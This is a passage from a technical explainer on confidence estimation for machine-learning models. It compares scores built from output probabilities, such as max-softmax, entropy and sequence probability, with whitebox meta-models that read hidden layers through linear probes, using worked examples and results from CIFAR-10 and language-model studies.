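# Blackbox and whitebox confidence estimation: what access to a model's internals adds to its output probabilities

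## What a confidence score is and what it can be computed from

Confidence estimation is the task of predicting whether a machine-learning model's answer to a particular input is correct. The estimate helps users decide whether to accept the answer or hand the case to a person. A useful estimate lets them accept most answers while catching most of the mistakes. Researchers call this selective prediction, and the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer goes back to Chow's work in the 1950s on the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

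Medical screening is a typical setting for deciding when a model should refer a case to a person. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, studied neural networks that classify microscope images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal. Most slides in a screening programme are negative, so a classifier that cleared the obvious ones and referred the doubtful ones would leave the cytopathologist more time for the slides that need it. The same decision arises with language models. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, consider fields such as healthcare and law, where a wrong answer is far worse than passing the question to a human.

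Much of the vocabulary comes from *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (Chen, Navrátil and colleagues, 2019; first circulated in 2018). The **base model** is the model whose answers are being judged, here the cell classifier or the language model. A **confidence score** is a number attached to one answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. It need not be a probability, as long as a user can set a threshold on it and refer any answer that falls below. A **meta-model** is a second model, usually small, that learns from the base model's past right and wrong answers to predict whether a new answer is correct. Its prediction serves as the confidence score.

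Many confidence scores need no meta-model. The most common one for a classifier is the probability of the predicted class, also called the max-softmax score, softmax response or maximum softmax probability. Work on language models often reports "uncertainty" instead of confidence. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) notes that some authors use the two words interchangeably, while others use "confidence" for a single response and "uncertainty" for the question as a whole. For ranking answers, an uncertainty score is equivalent to a confidence score with its sign flipped.

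### Output probabilities, hidden states and probes

An image classifier ends its computation with one number per class, the logit, which can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for deer. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the cat logit rises from 2 to 4, the probability of cat rises to 0.94. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many of classifiers' confident mistakes to the exponential's steep growth, because a small change in the logits can change the probabilities a lot.

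A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into next-token probabilities. The software then picks a token and feeds it back into the model. Programming interfaces usually report the probabilities as logarithms, called logprobs.

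A classifier produces one probability distribution per answer, over a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model produces one per token and has unlimited possible answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason methods for classifiers cannot be applied directly to language models. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording. Two correct phrasings of the same fact split the probability between them, so a low product does not necessarily mean the answer is wrong.

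A network computes its logits through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. The output of an intermediate layer, called a **hidden state**, is a vector of activations, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. A language model has one hidden state per layer at every token position, so a model with 32 layers produces 3,200 hidden states for 100 tokens of text, but only 100 sets of output probabilities.

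The meaning of each activation is not given in advance. A **linear probe** is one of the simplest tools for extracting information from activations. Researchers freeze the base model, run it on many inputs, and store the hidden states of one layer together with a label for each input. They then fit a linear classifier to these pairs. The classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If the label records whether the base model's answer was right, the probe is already a small meta-model. Chen and colleagues instead use probes to predict the class of the image and feed their outputs to a separate meta-model.

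### Measuring how well a score ranks answers

Testing a confidence score requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. In a set of five, for example, the three correct answers might have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5.

The usual measure is **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is 0.5 on average for a score with no information, and 1 for a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

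AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. It also does not reflect how often the base model is right, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider a defect for judging a whole system. Mistakes that go undetected hurt users, and a more accurate base model makes fewer mistakes.

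The **risk–coverage curve** takes in both. Coverage is the share of answers that the user accepts, and risk is the error rate among those accepted. To draw the curve, accept the most confident answer, then the two most confident, and so on down the list:

| Answers accepted | Score of the latest | Correct? | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | 40% | 0% |
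| 3 | 0.7 | no | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.6 | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.5 | no | 100% | 40% |

The area under this curve is **AURC**, and lower is better. For a finite set of N answers, Luo and colleagues compute it as a plain average,

AURC = (1/N) Σ_i R_i

where R_i is the error rate among the i most confident answers. Averaging the last column gives 0.197. A perfect ranking of the same five answers, with both mistakes at the bottom, would give 0.13. Rejecting answers at random leaves the expected risk at 40% whatever the coverage, for an AURC of 0.40.

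AURC depends heavily on the base model's error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, warns that a model with many errors will have a high AURC even if its score separates right from wrong perfectly. In the five-answer example, if only one answer were correct and it had the top score, AURC would be 0.54, worse than random rejection achieves on the better model. Comparing AURC values across different base models therefore doesn't show which confidence score is better. This problem mostly goes away when both scores are computed for the same answers from the same base model, because the error rate is then the same.

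Traub and colleagues also object to how AURC weighs mistakes. In a list of five answers ranked by confidence, a wrong answer at the top adds 0.46 to the AURC and a wrong answer at the bottom adds 0.04. Most of the gap comes from the first place or two in the ranking, so a single confident error can outweigh the errors ranked below it. Their alternative, AUGRC (area under the generalised risk–coverage curve), divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all answers instead of the number accepted, so moving a mistake up one place always adds the same amount. Across six datasets and 13 kinds of confidence score, switching to AUGRC substantially changed which scores ranked highest on five of the datasets.

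### Calibration is a separate property

A score is **calibrated** if its values match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

A calibrated score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a classifier is right on 80% of its images and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, its calibration is perfect. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold separates the mistakes from the rest. A score can also rank answers well while being badly calibrated. Dividing the five scores above by ten, so that they run from 0.09 down to 0.05, makes them far too low as probabilities but leaves AUROC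 at 0.83.

Calibration is still useful. Luo and colleagues note that if scores are perfectly calibrated, a user who accepts only answers scored above 0.8 knows that the error rate will stay below 20%. With only a ranking, the user would have to test it on answers with known outcomes to estimate the error rate.

Albzour and Lam found, on 917 cell images, that averaging the probabilities of two small networks improved the ranking of predictions by confidence but worsened calibration. They detected no significant difference in accuracy between the average and the better single network. AURC fell from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and it fell in all five test splits. The share of predictions that a user could accept, starting with the most confident, before meeting the first error rose from 18.3% to 72.8%. ECE got worse, rising from 0.0247 to 0.0339. They suggest that averaging pulls probabilities towards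 the middle, which can worsen calibration but also moderates confident errors that only one of the networks makes. The dataset is small, and the average missed more abnormal cells than the single network did (14 against 10), so these results do not make a good case for deploying the average.

The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. This can change the order of the max-softmax scores only when there are more than two classes, and Chen and colleagues found that it left ranking performance essentially unchanged on a ten-class problem.

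### Three levels of access

What a confidence score can draw on depends on what the model's owner exposes.

With **text-only access**, an estimator has the written answer but no probabilities. The user can ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. They can also train a separate model on answers that people or programs have already graded. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on responses from seven language models and reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven.

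The next level adds the **output probabilities**. A classifier normally returns the probability of every class, but a commercial language model tends to return only some of its token probabilities, or none. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned logprobs, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each step. Some services silently ignore requests for logprobs. Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that its interface for code written for OpenAI's models ignores the two fields that request them.

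At the third level, the estimator also has the model's **internal activations**. In practice this requires running the model on one's own machines, as Kang and colleagues observe, so only the company that owns a closed model can use its activations. How much the activations add therefore matters to anyone choosing between a closed and an open model, and to a company deciding what its interface should return.

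### Conflicting names for the levels

The literature has no settled names for these levels, and a method that one paper calls black-box may be white-box in another. For Chen and colleagues, a blackbox meta-model has the base model's probability vector as its only input, and a whitebox one can use the output of every layer. They had image classifiers in mind, which output probabilities. Most people receive only text from a chatbot, so Kang and colleagues keep "black-box" for text alone and put token probabilities in a middle category, "grey-box". Others have no middle category. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, class token probabilities as white-box, together with hidden states, and so do Agnimo and colleagues. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, likewise use "black-box"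 for models that expose neither logits nor hidden states. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) still uses "black-box" in the older sense, for a method that uses the probabilities of the answer options but no hidden states.

| Source | Text only | Output probabilities | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | no name | blackbox | whitebox |
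| *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* | no name | black-box | white-box |
| Kang and colleagues | black-box | grey-box | white-box |
| Agnimo and colleagues | black-box | white-box | white-box |
| Ou and colleagues | black-box | white-box | white-box |

The same method can be classified as black-box in one survey and white-box in another. P(True) scores an answer by the probability a language model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Kang and colleagues list it as black-box, while Ou and colleagues list it as white-box. A finding that white-box methods beat black-box ones may therefore mean only that scores computed from token probabilities beat scores computed from text, without showing whether hidden states add anything.

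From here on, *blackbox* means access to only the base model's output probabilities, as it did in 2018. *Whitebox* means access to the internal activations as well as the output probabilities, and *text-only* means access to the written answer without probabilities. P(True) is therefore a blackbox method, as is any score that combines token probabilities without using hidden states.

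## Confidence scores from output probabilities alone

For every input, a classifier returns one probability per class. The common blackbox scores are short formulas applied to that list. Sort the probabilities so that p_1 is the largest and p_2 the second largest, and write z_i for the logit behind p_i:

| Score | Formula | A confident answer has |
|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | p_1 | a high value |
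| Margin | p_1 − p_2 | a high value |
| Entropy | −Σ_i p_i ln p_i | a low value |
| Energy | −ln Σ_i e^(z_i) | a low value |

*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) uses all of these except the margin as baselines for a new method of detecting image classifiers' failures. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely.

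The formulas can rank the same answers differently. Suppose a classifier with ten classes looks at two images. For image A, it gives 0.55 to one class, 0.44 to another, and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other eight. For image B, it gives 0.55 to one class and 0.05 to each of the other nine. Max-softmax is 0.55 for both. The margin is 0.11 for A and 0.50 for B, so it ranks B as more confident. Entropy, measured with natural logarithms, is about 0.76 nats for A and 1.68 for B, so it ranks A as more confident, since lower entropy means higher confidence. With only two classes, all three scores rank answers in the same order, because p_2 is always 1 − p_1.

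Chow's rule provides a theoretical argument for max-softmax. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) states that max-softmax is the optimal score if the softmax probabilities equal the true probabilities of the classes. A and B would then each be right 55% of the time, and a user would have no reason to accept one before the other. So the margin and entropy can improve on max-softmax only if the probabilities are wrong in a way that their formulas correct for.

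The energy score is computed from the logits, which contain slightly more information than the probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41, and adding 10 to each lowers the energy to −12.41 without changing the softmax probabilities. The energy therefore can't be computed from the probabilities alone, so strictly speaking it is not a blackbox score.

It's unclear whether access to logits adds much. The negative energy equals the largest logit minus ln p_1, where p_1 is the top probability, so it is nearly equal to the largest logit when p_1 is close to 1. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested the largest logit as a confidence score for 12 open chat models on multiple-choice questions. Max-softmax, which is p_1 itself, had a higher average AUROC than the largest logit for ten of the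 12. They could not compare the two scores for two OpenAI models because OpenAI's API returned probabilities but no logits.

### The 2016 baseline

The usual reference for max-softmax is the 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel. They trained ordinary classifiers on images and text, then measured how well the probability of the predicted class separated right answers from wrong ones on test data.

| Test data | Error rate | Mean max-softmax of wrong answers | AUROC |
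|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 11.9% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Twitter (parts of speech) | 12.6% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Wrong answers often had high probabilities, but right answers tended to have higher ones. On CIFAR-10, wrong answers averaged a probability of 0.80, but a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time.

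The high average probabilities on wrong answers don't by themselves show that the probabilities are misleading when taken at face value, although Hendrycks and Gimpel read them that way. A classifier that is right on 95% of images and always reports 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, and its wrong answers also average 0.95. Their experiment with random noise is better evidence, because the MNIST classifier gave its predicted digit an average probability of 0.91 on images that contained no digit. The probabilities were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.90 for telling real digits from noise.

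They also scored answers by how far the probabilities were from uniform, which ranks answers exactly as entropy does. The results were close to those for max-softmax.

The same paper includes an early experiment with internal access. Hendrycks and Gimpel attached a decoder to a speech classifier to reconstruct the input from the network's internal representations, then trained a small network on top to tell clean recordings from ones with artificial noise. On other kinds of background noise and on Chinese speech, its average AUROC for detecting the unusual recordings was 0.97, against 0.80 for max-softmax. But this tested how well the method finds unusual inputs, which the classifier may still get right. The added network had also trained on noisy examples, while max-softmax had no training for the task, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of internal access from the effect of training.

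### Why rescaling a score rarely helps

Halving every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves AUROC unchanged because every pair of right and wrong answers keeps its order and ties remain ties. Taking the logarithm of max-softmax, squaring it or passing it through a fitted S-shaped curve may bring the scores closer to observed frequencies, but a user who accepts the top 80% of answers will still accept the same ones.

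A function with flat stretches can change AUROC because it creates ties. Histogram binning, a calibration method, does this by replacing all the scores in an interval with a single value. In the earlier set of five answers, the right ones scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5. Putting 0.8 and 0.7 in the same bin lowers AUROC from 0.83 to 0.75. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against binning in selective prediction for this reason.

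Temperature scaling is a less obvious case. With T as the constant that divides the logits, the probabilities become

p_i(T) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Dividing by T is a strictly increasing change to each logit, but it can change how inputs rank by top probability, because that probability also depends on the other logits, which differ between inputs. Dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, the top probability becomes 0.44 for image A and 0.27 for image B, because taking square roots enlarges B's nine small probabilities of 0.05. With T = 0.5, the order reverses, with 0.61 for A and 0.93 for B, because squaring makes B's small probabilities negligible while A's runner-up, at 0.44, still accounts for a large share of the total. With only two classes, the top probability depends only on the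 gap between the two logits, so dividing every gap by the same T cannot change the order of the inputs.

The reordering seems to matter little in practice. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and compared accuracy at each level of coverage with what a perfect ranking would achieve. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, much as Chen and colleagues had found with ten classes. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. However, Rabanser and Papernot cite other work in which temperature scaling gave small gains in AUROC.

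### Learning the score from past mistakes

The margin and entropy fix in advance how the smaller probabilities count. A learned blackbox meta-model works this out from the base model's own record. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the trained base model on labelled images that were not in its training set.
2. Store the full probability vector for each image, with a 1 if the prediction was right and a 0 if it was wrong.
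3. Train a small classifier to predict the 1 or 0 from the vector.
4. For a new image, use this classifier's probability of "right" as the confidence score.

Fresh images are necessary because a network usually gets nearly all of its training images right, which would leave the meta-model few mistakes to learn from.

The simplest choice for step 3 is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum s of the probabilities and turns it into a score, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). If the first input is always the probability of "cat" and the second always that of "dog", logistic regression can learn that the base model is less reliable on cats than on dogs, but it cannot pick out the largest probability. Giving every class the same weight doesn't help, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and every example would get the same score. Chen and colleagues sort the probabilities from largest to smallest,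 so the first input always belongs to the predicted class. A positive weight on that input and zero on the rest then gives the same ranking as max-softmax, while weights of +1 and −1 on the first two inputs and zero on the rest give the same ranking as the margin.

Their other choice, a gradient boosting machine, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the ones before. Trees can express conditions, so they might learn, for example, that a top probability of 0.55 is fairly safe when the runner-up is below 0.1 but risky when it is above 0.4. That rule would rank image B above image A, though trees fitted to a different record of mistakes could learn the opposite rule.

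Whether a trained predictor of the base model's mistakes helps depends on how much ranking error remains in the model's own confidence. Rabanser and Papernot note that if the predictor finds those mistakes better than the model's confidence does, the size of its advantage indicates how faulty the original ranking was. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the blackbox meta-models did no better than max-softmax when the training labels were clean, but beat it when many were wrong.

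If two images produce the same probability vector, every blackbox meta-model, however it is trained, gives them the same score, even if one answer is right and the other wrong.

### From one probability to many tokens

A confidence score for a language model's whole answer has to combine the probabilities of many tokens. The most direct way is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. For an answer y of n tokens to a question x, the **sequence probability** is

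P(y | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where t runs from 1 to n. Agnimo and colleagues abbreviate this as MSP, for "maximum sequence probability", which is easy to confuse with the identical abbreviation for maximum softmax probability.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and 40 such tokens give 0.13. A **length-normalised** score takes the n-th root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, which gives 0.95 in both cases. But one doubtful token may barely lower the score of a long answer. If a single invented date has a probability of 0.1 and the other 199 tokens are close to 1, the normalised score is 0.99. A **minimum-token** score takes the lowest probability in the answer, here 0.1, so it would flag the date, but it would also flag a harmless choice between two ways of starting a sentence.

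Longer answers have more room for mistakes, so length can itself help predict errors. Agnimo and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied documents, with unsupported passages marked by people. For Llama 2 13B, such passages appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of texts and 85% of the longest fifth. The number of tokens alone reached an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the uncertainty scores. Among texts of similar length, the token count helped little, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Sequence probability stayed informative within every length group for Mistral 7B but fell to around chance or below for the two Llama models. A test that pools short and long answers can therefore make a score look good at detecting errors when it is partly measuring length.

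Differences in wording are harder to correct for. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The relevant quantity is the total probability of all the strings that mean Paris, which are too many to list. They estimate it by sampling 50 answers, grouping them by meaning (with a second language model where simple text matching isn't enough), and taking the share of the largest group. This method needs only the text of the answers, not the token probabilities, but it requires 50 answers instead of one.

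Claim-conditioned probability is a partial remedy that takes less computation. It uses a separate language-inference model to check whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning of the claim. Agnimo and colleagues found it among the most dependable of 46 scores. However, its ranking of answers correlated strongly with that of plain sequence probability, which they still recommend as a baseline because it takes little computation.

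**P(True)** is the probability the model assigns to "True" when prompted to say whether its own answer is true. This avoids the wording problem because the verdict is a single token, however long or oddly worded the answer was. It requires one more pass through the model, and it works only if the model can judge answers better than it produces them, or at least differently. On RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Llama 2 13B and found P(True) uninformative for the other two models.

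### What post-training does to the probabilities

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, partly by having it imitate example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Nearly every model that the public uses has been through this second stage, called post-training.

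Pretraining favours calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answers to some set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower its training loss, so training should remove the discrepancy. This requires the model to be able to predict from the question alone which answer it is about to give. Reinforcement learning does not push models towards calibration in this way. In more than 650 evaluations that grouped answers by meaning, nearly all purely pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many post-trained ones were overconfident. Three versions of Mistral 7B help to identify the cause. The version trained only to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one that had also gone through direct preference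 optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs, did not.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They also ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The averages over the six models are:

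| Version | Accuracy | ECE of answer-letter probabilities | ECE of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Between the first and last rows, the error of the answer-letter probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. P(True) was also 0.16 higher on average when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest moving the answer into the user's message before asking the model to judge it, which improves calibration without retraining.

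*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score. Post-training can also make answers more sensitive to how a question is phrased, as *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports for the chat version of Llama 2 compared with its pretrained version.

A badly calibrated score can still rank answers well. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models from 2023 and 2024. Most were clearly overconfident, but the AUROC of their maximum softmax probability rose with the model's accuracy, from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Calibration error did not vary with accuracy in this way. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a useful threshold for declining to answer.

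The evidence on newer training methods is more mixed. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, further reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers. Its mean confidence on a competition exam rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper defines confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but a product of 0.88 over 300 tokens would require an average of 0.9996 per token, so the figure probably comes from a normalised score or from the final answer only. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. AUROC fell on four of the five, and its average fell from 0.776 to 0.749, although the paper's summary gives the first figure as 0.796. On three programming benchmarks, AUROC rose. Training also changed the model's answers and the mistakes among them, so a small change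 in AUROC is weak evidence that the confidence score itself got worse.

Written reasoning also makes the final answer's probability less useful as a confidence score. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that, in responses sampled before any reinforcement learning, the token stating the final decision almost always had a probability extremely close to 1, whether the decision was right or wrong. This is probably because the preceding text had already settled the answer and the token only repeated it. Scores such as 0.9991 and 0.9999 can still be ranked, but only with precise logprobs, and the real uncertainty may lie much earlier in the reasoning.

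Ma and colleagues found that a learned meta-model did not repair such distortions on the maths answers. They trained a small neural network on token-level statistics to predict whether those answers were right, and its average AUROC was only 0.575, below the untrained score's 0.749. On the programming benchmarks it did about as well as the model without it. They conclude that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations, but their predictor used only statistics of the generated tokens, so its failure is not evidence about the hidden states.

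## A meta-model that reads every layer: the 2018 design and experiment

A whitebox meta-model can distinguish two images that give a classifier the same output probabilities if their activations differ in the classifier's earlier layers. Chen and colleagues built a whitebox meta-model for image classifiers and compared it with max-softmax and with learned blackbox meta-models. Because the blackbox meta-models also learned from labelled mistakes, the comparison shows roughly how much of any gain over max-softmax comes from learning and how much from the activations.

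### From 17 layers to one score

The base model was a ResNet, a deep image classifier built from a stack of similar units. Such a network is a chain of functions,

F(x) = f_n(f_(n−1)(… f_2(f_1(x)) …))

where x is the image and f_i is the i-th layer. Write x_i for the output of layer i. The last output, x_n, is the vector of class probabilities, ŷ. Chen and colleagues counted each residual unit, which contains two convolutional layers, as a single layer, and this gave them 17 layers.

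With the trained base model frozen, they fitted a linear probe to each layer's output:

ŷ_i = softmax(W_i x_i + b_i)

The weights W_i and constants b_i are specific to that layer. The probes predict the class of the image, such as "deer" or "ship", not whether the base model was right. With ten classes and 17 probes, every image yields 170 numbers, which are the input to the meta-model G:

z = G(ŷ_1, ŷ_2, …, ŷ_n)

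The result, z, is the confidence score. G was either logistic regression, with one weight for each of the 170 numbers, or boosted trees. A small neural network performed almost identically to the trees.

Suppose the base model answers "deer" with a probability of 0.8. If the probes on the middle layers also rank "deer" highest, the answer is probably correct. If they rank "horse" highest, the answer is more likely to be wrong, which the output probabilities alone don't show. Boosted trees can learn a rule of this kind directly, and logistic regression can approximate it by adding up the evidence from each layer. The probes also simplify the meta-model's task by reducing thousands of activations to ten numbers that mean the same thing at every layer.

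Alain and Bengio (2016) had introduced these probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each layer contributes. They found that classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers, and Chen and colleagues saw mostly the same pattern. Chen and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer, which were more accurate on many of the early layers but made little difference to the final score.

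### The data and what it cost

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Chen and colleagues divided them so that the base model and the meta-model never trained on the same image:

| Images | Use |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | training the base model |
| 10,000 | training the probes and the meta-model |
| 10,000 | tuning settings |
| 10,000 | final test |

Holding images back to train the meta-model left fewer for the base model, which reached 90.4% accuracy on the test images, compared with the 92.5% reported for the same network trained on all 50,000. A developer with a fixed supply of labelled images would have to decide whether a better confidence score justifies the extra errors. Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, later designed a meta-model that also draws on several layers but trains on the base model's own training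 set, partly to avoid holding images back.

A second weakness of the split is that the probes and the meta-model trained on the same 10,000 images. A probe is usually more accurate on images it was fitted to than on new ones, so the meta-model probably learned from more accurate probe outputs than it received at test time. The usual remedy is to fit the probes on one part of the data and train the meta-model on their outputs for another.

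### Results with clean and corrupted labels

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment under three conditions. In the first, all labels were clean. In the second, they picked 30% of the base model's training images at random and replaced each label with one of the nine wrong ones. In the third, they also corrupted 30% of the labels used for training and tuning the meta-model. The test labels were always clean.

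The base model's accuracy on test images fell from 90.4% to 77.4% in the noisy conditions. This confirms that the corrupted labels included those used to train the base model, since it was frozen and noise in the meta-model's data alone could not have changed its answers.

They also ran each test on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. The two datasets have no classes in common, so any answer the base model gives to a CIFAR-100 image is wrong and should get a low confidence score. In each cell of the table, the first AUROC is for CIFAR-10 alone and the second is for the mixture.

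| Score | All labels clean | Noisy base, clean meta | Noisy base, noisy meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Blackbox, logistic regression | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Blackbox, boosted trees | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.77 |
| Probes, logistic regression | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| Probes, boosted trees | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.84 |

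With clean labels, neither training a meta-model nor using the base model's internals improved on max-softmax. The logistic meta-model on probes was worse, at 0.88. Chen and colleagues tried variants that used fewer of the inputs, but found no satisfactory explanation. Fitting the probes and the meta-model on the same images may have contributed, although the boosted trees were fitted the same way.

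With noisy labels throughout, the boosted probes beat max-softmax by 0.14. Of this gain, 0.06 came from the boosted blackbox meta-model, which used the same output probabilities as max-softmax but was also trained on labels showing which answers were right. That part required no activations. Adding the probes contributed the other 0.08. On the mixture with CIFAR-100, the blackbox meta-model contributed 0.05 of the 0.12 gain and the probes added 0.07. Comparing the probes only with max-softmax would therefore make the activations' contribution look nearly twice as large as it was.

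The test set is large enough that gaps of this size can't be due to which images it happened to include. With about 2,260 wrong answers and 7,740 right ones, the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.88 is well under 0.01. The published table has only one figure for each method and condition, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the base model were trained again.

It may seem odd that corrupting the meta-model's labels did so little harm. Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. If it is correct, the record marks it as correct only when the label is intact, which happens 70% of the time. If it is wrong, the record marks it as correct only when the corrupted label happens to match it, with a probability of 0.3 × 1/9, or 1/30. The probability that the record marks the answer as correct is then

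0.7p + (1 − p)/30 = 1/30 + (2/3)p

This rises steadily with p, so a meta-model that learned the noisy record perfectly would still rank the answers in the right order. The noise only increases the number of examples it needs to learn the pattern.

The argument depends on mistakes falling evenly on all images and classes, which human mistakes don't do. In *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund used a version of CIFAR-10 in which three people had independently labelled each image. Majority voting left 9% of the labels wrong, choosing one of the three at random left 17%, and deliberately picking a wrong label whenever there was one left 40%. A rate of 30% is therefore high for crowdsourced labels of simple photographs, though Chen and colleagues present it as a realistic scenario. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite evidence that networks memorise real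 labelling mistakes more readily than artificial ones at the same rate, so a lower rate of human error could still do considerable damage.

### Which layers the meta-model used

To find out which probe outputs mattered, Chen and colleagues measured how much the boosted trees reduced the error by splitting on each one. This gives a rough estimate of each output's contribution.

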